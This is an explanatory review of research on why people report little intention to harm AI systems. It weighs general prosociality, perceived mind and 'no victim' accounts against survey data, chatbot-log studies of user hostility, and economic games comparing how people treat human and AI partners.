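# Why people report little intention to harm AI systems: general prosociality and perceived mind

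## The finding and the terms needed to explain it

Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study how people treat artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, voice assistants and social robots, and how far people extend to them the moral concern they have for humans and animals. Some of them study whether people would mistreat an AI by insulting, tormenting or damaging it, whether people think this is wrong, and why. People report little intention to harm AI systems, even though few of them believe that any existing AI can feel.

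*Moral Concern for AI* measured this reluctance in a laboratory game, in which 498 US participants played three rounds with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. In each round they could harm the model for a small cash bonus, after which it would act out vivid suffering, or leave it alone and receive its thanks. They chose harm in an average of 1.4 rounds, just under half, although they generally doubted that AIs can suffer. But the game measured behavior rather than stated intentions, and the bonus gave participants a motive that people filling in a questionnaire lack.

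About 17% of US adults think that some current AIs are sentient, according to a November 2026 survey of 1,344 people reported in the Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026). The other 83% include people who are unsure. In the 2024 wave of the same survey, 38% said they were not sure whether sentient AIs exist, according to *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026). Most people do not say that an AI can feel, but many still hold back from hurting one.

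### Intent, disposition and moral status

Intent to harm here means a person's own statement of how likely or willing they are to mistreat an AI. Surveys often measure something different, which is whether people think mistreating an AI is wrong. For example, *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "Physically damaging robots/AIs without their consent is wrong." A person can agree with that and still expect to swear at a chatbot, or see nothing wrong with smashing a robot and have no plans to smash one. In *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020), "intention to harm" refers to an observer's reading of somebody else's act. Participants watched 16 video clips of violence and abuse and rated the intention to harm in each.

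General prosociality is a person's disposition to help others and not to harm them, whoever they are. The term can mislead because some researchers use "prosociality" for an AI's behaviour. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) applies the word to an AI that expresses and recognises emotions, cooperates and makes moral judgements. The study found that people thought it much more wrong to harm an AI with these features. This finding shows which AIs attract concern, but leaves open whether generally prosocial people avoid harming AIs of every kind.

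General prosociality also differs from compassion, which Pauketat (2021) defines in *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* as an emotion that arises in response to others' suffering and comes with a motivation to help. A person must perceive suffering to feel compassion, but a settled disposition not to hurt things might not depend on perceiving it.

Sentience is the capacity to have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain, but survey respondents may understand the word more broadly. When Pauketat, Shank and colleagues asked 100 US adults to rank the capacities they associated with sentience, the participants emphasised feelings but also included self-awareness, free will, human-like intelligence and life. A respondent who denies that a chatbot is sentient could therefore mean that it is not alive, without having thought much about whether it can feel pain.

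A thing has moral patiency if someone can wrong it. Kicking a vending machine may wrong its owner, but most people would say it does not wrong the machine. According to *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, some researchers have proposed sentience as a precondition for entering the moral circle, the boundary around everything that receives moral consideration. The public seems to link sentience and moral patiency less closely. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 AI and non-AI entities. They gave the AIs low scores for the capacity to feel, with ChatGPT level with a rock on pleasure and pain, but somewhat higher scores for moral patiency.

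### The two dimensions of perceived mind

Mind perception refers to the mental capacities that people attribute to an entity. People can attribute capacities that the entity lacks or overlook ones it has.

The most widely used model comes from a web survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that people place things on a single scale from less mind to more. Gray and colleagues tested this with 13 characters. Seven were living humans, including a fetus, a man in a persistent vegetative state and the respondent. The others were a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a sociable robot that responded to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling. Eighteen versions of the survey each covered one mental capacity, such as pain or planning, and six each covered one personal judgement,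 such as which character the respondent liked more. Respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a five-point scale. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys.

The researchers then averaged the ratings for each character and applied factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds which ratings rise and fall together. Two clusters emerged:

- Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy.
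- Agency covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

Some of these capacities belong to their cluster far more clearly than others. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) list the loadings in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*. A loading measures how closely a capacity follows a dimension, up to a maximum of 1. Hunger loads 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, while self-control loads 0.18 on experience and 0.97 on agency. Consciousness is split almost evenly, with 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, so asking whether an AI is "conscious" is a rather poor substitute for asking whether it can feel pain.

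Researchers disagree about how many dimensions perceived mind has. In the 2007 data, experience accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for 8%, and other researchers have since proposed models with one dimension or three. The three-dimensional model splits agency in two but leaves experience intact, which matters here because experience is the dimension most relevant to harm.

For one of the six personal judgements, respondents said which of two characters would be more painful for them to harm if they were forced to harm one. Across the 13 characters, the answers correlated 0.85 with experience and only 0.26 with agency. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfect linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation.) When respondents judged which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with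 experience. Gray and colleagues concluded that perceived agency is linked to being a moral agent, someone who can do right or wrong, and perceived experience to being a moral patient.

The harm result is the main empirical basis for the idea that people spare what they think can feel. It rests on 13 characters, only one of them a machine. Respondents had only to say which of two harms would be worse, so someone who would hate to hurt any of the characters and someone who would barely mind could give identical answers. The correlation therefore helps to explain why people would rather harm a robot than a child, but it does not measure how reluctant they are to harm anything at all, which is where a general disposition would show up.

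*On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* summarises the 2007 result as placing robots at moderate agency and low experience on this map. If protection from harm depends on experience, machines in that position have little of it.

### Moral wrongs as an agent harming a patient

The two dimensions became the basis of a broader theory of moral judgement. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012), in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, argue that people understand moral wrongs through a mental template with two roles, an intentional agent and a suffering patient. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, use the same structure to define harm as one perceived mind intentionally causing damage to another. Under this definition, whether an act counts as harm depends on whether the observer sees a mind in each role.

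When a man kicks a dog, he is the agent and the dog is the patient, and most observers will condemn him at once. If he kicks a rock, there is no patient, and if the rock rolls downhill and breaks his foot, there is no agent. Neither event looks like a moral wrong. According to the theory, when two people disagree about kicking a robot dog, they disagree about whether the robot can be a patient. Jake Womick, Emily Kubin and Kurt Gray make a parallel argument about politics in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Who is a victim?* (2026). They argue that people differ in whom they assume to be vulnerable, and that changing those assumptions in experiments changes people's moral evaluations.

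People do not always give more protection to an entity when they perceive more mind in it. Kurt Gray and Wegner also proposed that people tend to cast an entity as either an agent or a patient, so that a strong impression of one weakens the other. Ladak, Harris and Anthis point out in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities* that this leaves the effect of an AI's apparent agency uncertain. The 2007 correlations suggest that an AI that seems to plan and control itself should gain a little moral consideration, but the typecasting idea suggests it could lose some. On either view, people would not necessarily become much more reluctant to mistreat a chatbot as it became cleverer.

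The dyadic theory can explain why someone would call an act wrong, but whether they intend to do it is a separate question. As *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* notes in connection with violence against animals, the theory takes the standpoint of an observer. A person considering a harmful act is the would-be agent, who has temptations, habits and a self-image to deal with as well as a view of the victim.

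### Three accounts of the same reluctance

On the prosociality account, people avoid harming AI because they are generally disinclined to harm others, whether a stranger, a cat or a chatbot. Their beliefs about the chatbot's inner life have little effect.

According to the perceived-mind account, people avoid harming an AI to the extent that they think it can feel or has a mind, so those who attribute more experience to it should be more reluctant to harm it.

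According to the no-victim account, people report little intention to harm AI systems because they don't think these systems can be harmed. Tormenting a chatbot seems pointless to them, much as humiliating a dishwasher would.

These explanations can be true together, of different people or even of one person. The first two are also harder to separate than they look. A disposition to be kind to others "whoever the other is" extends to a chatbot only if the person counts it as an other, which may require some impression that it has a mind.

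A more serious complication is that perceived mind appears in two of the accounts, with opposite implications. People who see a mind in an AI system may hold back for the system's sake. According to the review *Robots As Intentional Agents*, people feel less guilty about harmful acts when they see no mind, which suggests that disbelief should make them readier to mistreat AI. But disbelief can also make the question about harm meaningless. Tanibe and colleagues (2017) raised this problem in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, noting that the 2007 survey left unclear what "harming" an entity that cannot feel pain would mean. They asked instead about specific acts, such as throwing a robot away.

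The conflict eases because the effect of disbelief depends on the motive for the harm. Someone who wants to cause suffering has no reason to harm a target they don't believe can suffer. But if they want something else, such as money or amusement, the same disbelief removes their reason to refrain. When a survey question mentions "harm" without saying what anyone would gain by it, respondents have to imagine a motive themselves, and may find none.

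Suppose that a survey asks a respondent, Anna, how likely she is to torment a chatbot, and she ticks "very unlikely".

If the prosociality account is right about Anna, her answer has little to do with the chatbot. She would tick the same box for a colleague or a stray dog. Her answer wouldn't change if an engineer convinced her that the chatbot feels nothing, or that it feels a great deal.

Perhaps, though, Anna has noticed that the chatbot sounds wounded when people insult it, and she suspects that it may feel something. On this perceived-mind reading, the engineer's assurance that the system feels nothing should weaken her restraint. Her answer might still not change much, because she may have no urge to restrain in the first place, with no irritation to vent and no curiosity about what the chatbot would do.

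Under the no-victim account, Anna finds the question slightly absurd, but the form has no box for "this makes no sense", so she ticks the lowest one. That evening she may call the chatbot an idiot and think nothing of it, because she believes there is nobody there to torment. If the engineer then persuaded her that the chatbot can suffer, the question would make sense to her. She would probably tick "very unlikely" again, this time out of concern for the chatbot, so the researcher would see no difference between her two forms.

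## What people say they would do to AI and what they do

Anna had to say how likely she was to torment a chatbot. Many of the figures on public concern for AI come from other questions, such as whether AI systems deserve respect or whether people have ever sworn at one. The answers are useful, but they are only indirect evidence of intent to harm.

### Four kinds of question

Suppose a researcher wants to know how people would treat a household robot. She could ask them:

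- whether it is wrong to hit the robot
- whether a law or some other rule should protect it
- how likely they are to hit it themselves
- whether they have ever hit one

People's support for protecting AI systems may not match how they treat those systems, just as their moral judgements may not match what they intend to do. For example, many drivers who support speed limits also break them.

Support for protecting AIs also falls as the proposed protection gets stronger. In the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), 75% of US adults in 2021 agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, but only 37% supported granting them legal rights.

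The 17% figure for belief in sentient AI comes from the latest wave of AIMS, the Sentience Institute's repeated survey of US adults. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) list the subjects of the survey's 86 questions in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*. The list includes the mental faculties people see in AI, moral concern for it, fear of it, possible bans and the respondent's own use of AI, but not the respondent's willingness to mistreat an AI.

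Anthis and colleagues also describe a study that asked people whether they themselves would do something to help robots. Spence and colleagues showed 167 undergraduates a video in which either a human or a robot asked them to sign a petition for robot rights, and 46% said they would sign. In another study, Gabriel Lima and colleagues presented 11 possible AI rights to more than 1,400 people, who tended to reject most of them, but not protection from cruel treatment.

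None of these studies reports an average answer to a question like "How likely are you to mistreat an AI?", which would be the most direct evidence. Readers can only estimate it from what people condemn, what they would protect and how they have behaved.

### Falling respect, steady belief

The Sentience Institute has run the main AIMS survey five times, with a new nationally representative sample each time: 1,232 US adults in late 2021, 1,169 in spring 2023, 1,099 in late 2024, 1,151 in November 2025 and 1,344 in November 2026. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

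| Share of US adults who agreed or said yes | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| Sentient AIs should have welfare standards | 59% | 51% |
| AIs should be subservient to humans | 80% | 85% |
| Some current AIs are sentient | 18% | 17% |

The 11-point fall in respect and the 8-point fall in support for welfare standards are both much too large to be explained by sampling error. The share of people who believe some current AIs are sentient barely moved, from about one in five in 2023 to 17% in 2024. The share who saw emotions and feelings in AI rose between 2021 and 2023 but was back to its 2021 level by 2026.

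These trends don't fit well with a simple perceived-mind account, in which people's concern for AI depends only on how much mind they see in it. Respect dropped even though beliefs about AI minds ended up where they began. However, the respect question concerns AIs that are assumed to be sentient, so beliefs about today's systems may not affect the answers much. Fear may have caused the drop. The Sentience Institute found that people had become more worried about AI harming them, and Janet Pauketat, who led the survey, thinks they are reacting against sentient AIs as if these "were already here". A frightened respondent might well think that AI deserves less respect without wanting to abuse it.

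The 2021 wave also included items on deliberate harm. Pauketat and colleagues found that 68% of people agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from physical damage without their consent, 76% agreed that they should be protected from retaliatory punishment, and 82% agreed that they should be protected from people who would intentionally inflict mental or physical pain. Agreement was highest for the item that mentioned pain and lowest for the one about physical damage, which can also happen to things that don't feel. That fits the idea that people care about whether something can feel, although the items differ in other ways too.

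These items have a more basic limitation as evidence about intent. They concern protecting sentient AIs from harm in general, not what respondents themselves plan to do, and most people do not believe sentient AIs exist yet.

In their comparison of two samples from 2024, Pauketat and colleagues explain that "agreement" includes people who only somewhat agree, and that the percentages leave out everyone who chose "No opinion". I might expect someone who finds talk of harming an AI meaningless to choose that option. If many such people do, the published percentages overstate how much of the public objects to harming AI.

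Results also depend on where participants are recruited. The same researchers put the 2024 questions to 1,510 people on Prolific, a platform many academics use to recruit participants. Prolific users showed less moral concern for AI than the nationally representative sample, and more of them denied that sentient AIs exist (64% against 45%). Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern. The average level of concern in a Prolific experiment is therefore an unreliable estimate of the general public's, though comparisons between groups within the experiment are less affected.

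AIMS includes one question about actual mistreatment, but it covers what people have seen rather than done. In the 2024 national sample, 4% had directly witnessed robot abuse, and 13% had seen it in a GIF or other visual media. Respondents probably thought of physical abuse, such as somebody kicking a machine, whereas much of the mistreatment people can now commit is done by typing.

### Hostile messages in chat logs

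Lima and Morisseau (2025) pointed out in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* that nobody could measure how often people insult assistants such as Siri and Alexa, because Apple, Amazon and Google keep the conversations private. Instead, researchers had written offensive messages themselves to test the assistants' replies, or asked volunteers to rate such exchanges.

One large public collection contains a million chatbot conversations from April to August 2023, gathered from a demonstration of one model and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors try out and compare language models. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed the 777,453 English conversations, which contain about 1.5 million user messages to 25 models.

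The study used two methods to look for mistreatment. The first searched for word patterns such as insults, threats, profanity and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to make a model ignore its rules. The second used labels from OpenAI's moderation software, which detects toxic content but cannot distinguish attacks on the model from requests for it to write something toxic. In total, 4.96% of user messages were flagged by at least one method.

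Most of the flagged messages were not attacks on the model. Zeng and colleagues had another language model check samples of them, with instructions to reject quotations, fiction, role play and translation requests. It classified only 21 of 70 apparent insults and 9 of 78 messages flagged for profanity as real hostility towards the assistant. After correcting a narrower set of flags for such errors, the researchers estimated that users mistreated the model in 0.90% of their messages.

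Even that figure includes many cases that have little to do with cruelty. About half of the genuine cases from the word list involved coercion or requests for sexual content. A user who orders a model to ignore its previous instructions usually wants an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give.

The estimate could also be too low. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found abuse in 4 of them. Zeng and colleagues also warn against applying their rates to ordinary use, because visitors to Chatbot Arena come to test models, often by provoking them.

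We may learn more about users' motives from when they are hostile than from how often. Jailbreaks and aggressive demands were most common in the first message, which suggests that users had prepared them. Insults, threats and profanity became more common as conversations went on. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, the word list flagged such language in 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. These percentages include false alarms, but false alarms alone seem unlikely to explain why the rate more than doubled.

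Hostility was also more likely after the model had apologised. The word list flagged 3.16% of messages that followed an apology, compared with 1.66% of those that followed other replies. Zeng and colleagues suspect that empty apologies annoy people, since more than half of the actual apologies they checked came without a fix. They haven't shown that apologies cause the hostility, and a difficult task could easily produce both.

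Many users seem to lose their temper when a model fails them, but some are hostile from the start. The share of conversations containing harassment varied thirteenfold between models. Most of that variation was already present in users' opening messages, so some models attracted more hostile or provocative users than others.

### One in three, 6% or 70%

Searchable, an analytics company, found that 33% of US chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words they typed or spoke were derogatory, according to *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026), an article from NEWStalk 870, a radio station in Washington state. Cawley (2026) also reported the one-third figure in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, published in November by the technology site TechRadar.

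Searchable analysed real messages, although the radio station calls this a survey. *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, reports that there were 8 million messages, from September 2025 to September 2026. The 33% therefore describes what people did, whether or not they would have admitted it. The Ukrainian article also says that a third of users insult chatbots "regularly", which is a much stronger claim than that they did so once in a year. Its wording suggests that users volunteered their messages. If they did, the sample may be less abusive than average, because people with embarrassing chats have a reason not to share them.

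Searchable also looked at what provoked the hostile messages. The Taiwanese news article *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that 52% of them came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request, and another 8% came after it had refused a request or lectured the user. This is consistent with the Chatbot Arena data, where anger built up during a conversation.

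The figure of one user in three is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' estimate of less than one message in a hundred, because people send a lot of messages. If each message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an insult, and a user sends 400 messages in a year, the chance that at least one of them contains an insult is 1 − 0.999^400, or about 33%. This is only an illustration, because real users differ from one another and their insults come in bursts. The Chatbot Arena data don't show how many people are responsible for the abuse, because they contain no user identifiers.

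Survey results on what people admit to doing vary far more. Heise online's *Men insult AI bots* reports that 6% of the 1,005 people in an earlier survey by Bitkom, the German IT industry association, said they had insulted an AI chatbot. If some of them had never used a chatbot, the share among users would be higher. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that nearly 70% of users surveyed by Tidio, which sells customer-service chatbots, admitted they had sworn at a chatbot out of frustration.

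The wording probably explains part of this difference. People who say "I insulted it" are admitting to an attack, whereas "I swore out of frustration" includes an excuse and might only mean cursing at the screen. Customer-service bots may also provoke people more, since many users come to them with a problem and would rather speak to a human. Because the samples came from different places and involved different kinds of chatbot, I would not treat either percentage as the true rate of insults.

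### When an outburst counts as intended harm

Someone who calls a chatbot useless after it has made the same mistake four times is probably not trying to harm it, if trying to harm something requires believing that it can be harmed. Lima and Morisseau suggest that insults to AI assistants can be playful, or an innocent way to release tension, like other kinds of swearing. They argue that researchers cannot tell which kind of insult they are looking at without the context.

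In 2008, De Angeli and Brahnam examined conversations with a chatbot called Jabberwacky. Users' insults and sexual comments differed from the curses that people direct at faulty equipment, and were far more frequent and aggressive than those in conversations between humans. The researchers concluded that users knew their words were harmless. In their view, people treated the chatbot as "something not quite an object and yet not quite human".

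If users knew their words were harmless, they did not intend to hurt Jabberwacky in any ordinary sense. But some evidently enjoyed humiliating it, which is more than venting. A person can want to act out cruelty while being sure that nobody suffers, as a player can enjoy being vicious in a video game. Whether this is "intent to harm" depends partly on the definition. Here, it counts if the person regards the behaviour as mistreatment and says they are likely to do it. Many users would presumably say instead that they were just messing around.

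Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models" in its usage policy since 12 November 2026, as quoted by NEWStalk 870. The typical outburst in the logs seems to fall outside this rule because it is brief and follows a bad answer. The published rates don't separate such outbursts from sustained abuse, but researchers could use a similar test and count only abuse that continues for several messages without obvious provocation.

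The logs are therefore weak evidence against people's claims that they would not harm an AI. They count more against the strongest form of the prosociality account, which holds that people show the same restraint toward everyone and everything. If that were right, users should have been about as civil to Jabberwacky as people are to each other, but they were much less civil. I wouldn't put too much weight on one old chatbot whose users had little to lose by being rude, but the finding suggests that a person's general kindness weakens when the target is a machine.

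### Why answers and conduct come apart

Even answers to a direct question about intent would not reliably predict what people do. One reason is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. To avoid seeming cruel, people could understate their intent to harm an AI, their past insults, or both.

It is less clear how strong the bias is here. Swearing at software is a minor social offence, and some people may find it more embarrassing to admit that they worry about a chatbot's feelings. Nearly 70% of people in the Tidio survey admitted to swearing, so most of them cannot have been too ashamed to say so. The bias is likely to be stronger when a question uses words like "torment" or "cruelty", because anyone who says yes is admitting to something wrong.

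Differences between men and women hint that what people admit might not match what they do. In the Bitkom survey, 9% of men and 3% of women said they had insulted a chatbot. In Searchable's message data, men used only 33% more derogatory language than women. Perhaps women are more reluctant to admit to insults, or men are quicker to boast of them. But the contrast may have nothing to do with honesty, because the two sources covered different countries, and Bitkom counted people while Searchable counted words.

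When nearly everyone ticks the lowest option on the answer scale, the results hide differences between people, a problem known as a floor effect. Someone who would be horrified to hurt a robot and someone who has never thought about it can both tick "very unlikely". This leaves researchers with almost no variation to explain, whichever account of people's restraint is correct. Social desirability bias makes the problem worse by pushing the remaining answers towards the same end of the scale.

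Even when everyone answers honestly, a gap remains between intention and behaviour. Anthis and colleagues discuss the closely related gap between attitudes and behaviour, giving the example of online privacy, which people say they are very concerned about but do little to protect.

With chatbots, part of the gap may come from a difference in mood. People are usually calm when they fill in a questionnaire, and they imagine behaving calmly. The same people may insult a chatbot on impulse when a conversation is going badly. If so, sincere statements of intent could still predict outbursts poorly. They might better predict deliberate acts, such as tormenting a chatbot for fun.

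The gap can also arise because the acts people are asked about differ from the acts that are observed. Someone who says it is wrong to inflict pain on a sentient robot has not said whether they would call ChatGPT an idiot. To test whether people do what they say they would, researchers would need to ask them about a specific act towards a specific system, then observe the same people using that system. Comparing AIMS percentages with Searchable's message counts is not such a test, because they cover different people, acts and AIs.

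Attitudes are still worth measuring for their own sake, as Anthis and colleagues argue. Many people vote for compulsory recycling, although few recycle before it is required. Similarly, a person who swears at chatbots could vote for AI welfare standards. The AIMS figures may therefore be a better guide to the policies people would support than to how they treat AI systems.

### Expectations of other people

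Survey answers can be much more negative when the question is about what other people would do. In December 2023, YouGov asked 2,082 British adults about an AI that can think and learn like a human being, and 53% said that humans have a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility to treat such a system well. But when YouGov asked how people would treat an AI that could think or feel like a human, only 15% expected them to treat it well, and 50% expected poor treatment.

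The 50% is not good evidence of what respondents would do themselves. Survey researchers sometimes ask about other people to get around social desirability bias, hoping that respondents will indirectly reveal their own inclinations, but this works only if respondents judge others by themselves. Here they may have been thinking of companies that would exploit the AI for profit, or of how people treat farm animals. They may also believe that they are kinder than most people.

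The YouGov poll also doesn't imply that most individuals would be cruel. If 95 people in 100 were considerate and the other 5 were vicious, a respondent could reasonably say that "people" would treat the AI poorly, because those 5 could do a lot of damage. YouGov did not report how respondents themselves would treat the AI, so the poll can't show how much their expectations of themselves and others differ.

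The responses show that people can recognise a duty to treat a humanlike AI well but have little confidence that others will do so. The AI in the question could think or feel like a human, so the half who expected poor treatment did not think a humanlike mind would be enough to protect it.

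## Kindness as a general trait

The Britons who expected people to treat a humanlike AI poorly took a dim view of human nature. The trait version of the prosociality account is more optimistic. It explains low intent to harm AI with three premises:

1. People differ in a stable disposition not to harm others.
2. The disposition keeps working when the "other" is a machine.
3. Most people have plenty of it.

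If all three are true, most people should say they are unlikely to harm an AI.

If kinder people report less intention to harm AI systems, that can explain why some people report less than others, but not why most people report so little. Kindness can explain the low average only if most people are kind. If kind people were rare, the link between kindness and restraint could be just as strong while most people reported high intent.

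How much kindness is enough also depends on the temptation. Even a mildly decent person will leave a chatbot alone, since that requires no sacrifice, but giving up money for its sake takes more kindness.

### Measuring kindness and its opposite

Psychologists measure the disposition in several ways. Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to someone else's payoff compared with their own. In one common test, the SVO Slider Measure, respondents make six choices about dividing points with a stranger. In one of them the respondent gets 85 points regardless, and decides whether the stranger gets 85, 15 or something in between. The researcher averages the points the respondent kept (S) and the points the stranger received (O), and turns them into an angle:

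angle = arctan[(O − 50) / (S − 50)]

Someone who keeps an average of 80 points and gives a stranger 70 has a score of about 34°, which is in the prosocial range (roughly 22° to 57°). People who maximise their own points and ignore the stranger's score near 0°. Those who score below about −12° care mainly about getting more points than the stranger.

Empathy questionnaires ask about feelings. In the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, respondents rate how well statements such as "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me" describe them.

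Honesty-Humility is one of six traits in the HEXACO model of personality, and covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. The 60-item HEXACO questionnaire measures it with ten statements, including one about being willing to steal a million dollars if there were no chance of getting caught. Respondents answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Researchers reverse the scores for statements like the one about stealing, then average all ten scores.

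Dark-trait scales measure traits opposed to kindness. The Short Dark Triad measures manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy, with statements such as "Payback needs to be quick and nasty." Other scales measure everyday sadism, the enjoyment of other people's pain. Sadism may be especially relevant to AI because it gives people a motive to be cruel when they have nothing else to gain. But a low score on a dark trait doesn't mean someone is kind, since a person who doesn't enjoy cruelty may still have little concern for others.

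Most people seem to score moderately on the kind side of these scales. *In bot we trust?* (2023), a study from the London School of Economics, reported an average Honesty-Humility score of 3.57 out of 5 (standard deviation 0.60) among 539 online participants. If the scores follow a bell curve, about five people in six are above the midpoint of 3. However, these are self-ratings, and people may flatter themselves.

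Most items on these scales are about people, and the stranger in the slider test is also a person. The scales and the test measure kindness to humans, so researchers need other evidence that it extends to machines.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

Economic games provide some of that evidence, because researchers can change the partner while keeping the rules the same. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine such experiments in *Algorithm exploitation*. In their Trust game, the first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents.

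Of the second players, 75% chose the fair split when a human had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had. They had expected no worse behaviour from the AI, with 83% predicting that it would cooperate, compared with 79% for a human. Taking the 100 points instead goes beyond ordinary stinginess, because the first player gives up a safe 30 points and ends up with none.

| Decision | Does exploiting a cooperative partner pay? | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
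|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | No | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | Yes | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | Yes | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | No | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | Yes | 43% | 22% |

Participants treated AI clearly worse than humans only when they could profit from doing so. In the Stag Hunt, a player who abandons a cooperative partner finishes ahead of that partner but earns less than by cooperating. In that game, the difference in how participants treated human and AI partners was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that participants cared less about the AI's losses when they stood to gain, rather than wanting to beat or hurt it.

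Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game so that a partner's earlier cooperation was purely kind, because the partner gained nothing extra from it. Most participants still exploited the kind AI, and they felt much less guilty than those who exploited a kind human.

This pattern is not universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the Trust game, second players chose the fair split 66% of the time with a human and 56% with an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, participants cooperated 41% of the time with a human and 42% with an AI. On a guilt scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

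The Japanese participants were no more cooperative with humans than the Americans were, so greater general kindness is unlikely to explain the result. They seem to have extended their usual cooperativeness to AI systems. The reason is unclear. Some earlier research found that more people in Japan than in the United States believe robots can have emotions, which would support the perceived-mind account, but other research found that people in Japan view robots less positively.

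Work with language models has also found less cooperation, but apparently for a different reason. According to PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), participants in five games cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions. They expected it to be selfish and protected themselves, whereas those in *Algorithm exploitation* expected AI to be as cooperative as a human. Someone who refuses to cooperate for fear of betrayal may still be kind, so these results are weaker evidence about kindness.

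Cooperation doesn't prove kindness, because a person can cooperate to avoid a penalty without caring about the partner. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) found that incentives can reduce people's bias against partners they assume to be machines.

### Kinder people are kinder to bots too

The London study examined both the trait and a machine partner in one experiment. It used the Trust game with the same payoffs and randomly told second players that either a human or a bot had trusted them. The second players chose the fair split 58% of the time with a human and 42% of the time with a bot.

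People who scored higher on Honesty-Humility were more likely to choose a fair split, whether their partner was a human or a bot. Each extra point on the five-point scale raised the chance of a fair split by 11.5 percentage points on average. Agreeableness had a smaller effect of 6.8 percentage points. Neither trait's effect differed detectably between bot and human partners. General attitudes towards AI did not predict what people did.

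These results support the premise that kindness "keeps working" with machines in the sense that kinder people treat machines better than less kind people do, but they contradict the idea that people are as kind to machines as to humans. The penalty for being a bot was about 16 percentage points, equal to the effect of a 1.4-point drop in Honesty-Humility. Participants therefore treated the bot roughly as a group more than two standard deviations lower in that trait would have treated a human.

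The finding that Honesty-Humility has the same effect with human and bot partners is uncertain. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference between humans and bots, not a difference in the trait's effect with each. Their estimate is so imprecise that the effect with bots could be anywhere from zero to about twice the effect with humans.

Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers*, found signs that the trait Honesty-Humility is less strongly linked to sharing with computers than with humans. In their Dictator Game, where one player decides how much money to give another, Honesty-Humility correlated 0.21 with giving to a human and 0.11 with giving to a computer. In a two-player game about contributing to a common pot, the correlations were 0.10 with a human partner and 0.04 with a computer, and neither was statistically significant.

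Participants who gave money to the computer said they had acted as if they were playing with humans. Nielsen and colleagues concluded that confusion explains some of the giving. If so, some of the apparent kindness to machines is meant for an imagined person.

### When nobody collects the money

A computer has no use for money, so participants might wonder where its winnings go. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, looked at the instructions for 160 earlier studies and found that 132 didn't tell participants. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people to test whether it matters where the winnings go.

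Participants made 30 choices between a split that favoured themselves and a less selfish one. Some had a human partner. The rest had a machine, and most of these learned what would happen to its earnings. The rates of sharing were:

- 30% with a human
- 24% with a machine whose earnings went to a person, either its programmer or another participant
- 13% when the machine kept the earnings
- 9% when nobody received them
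- 14% when the instructions left the matter open

People shared a little less when a machine was involved, even if a human would collect the money. Sharing fell more when no human would benefit.

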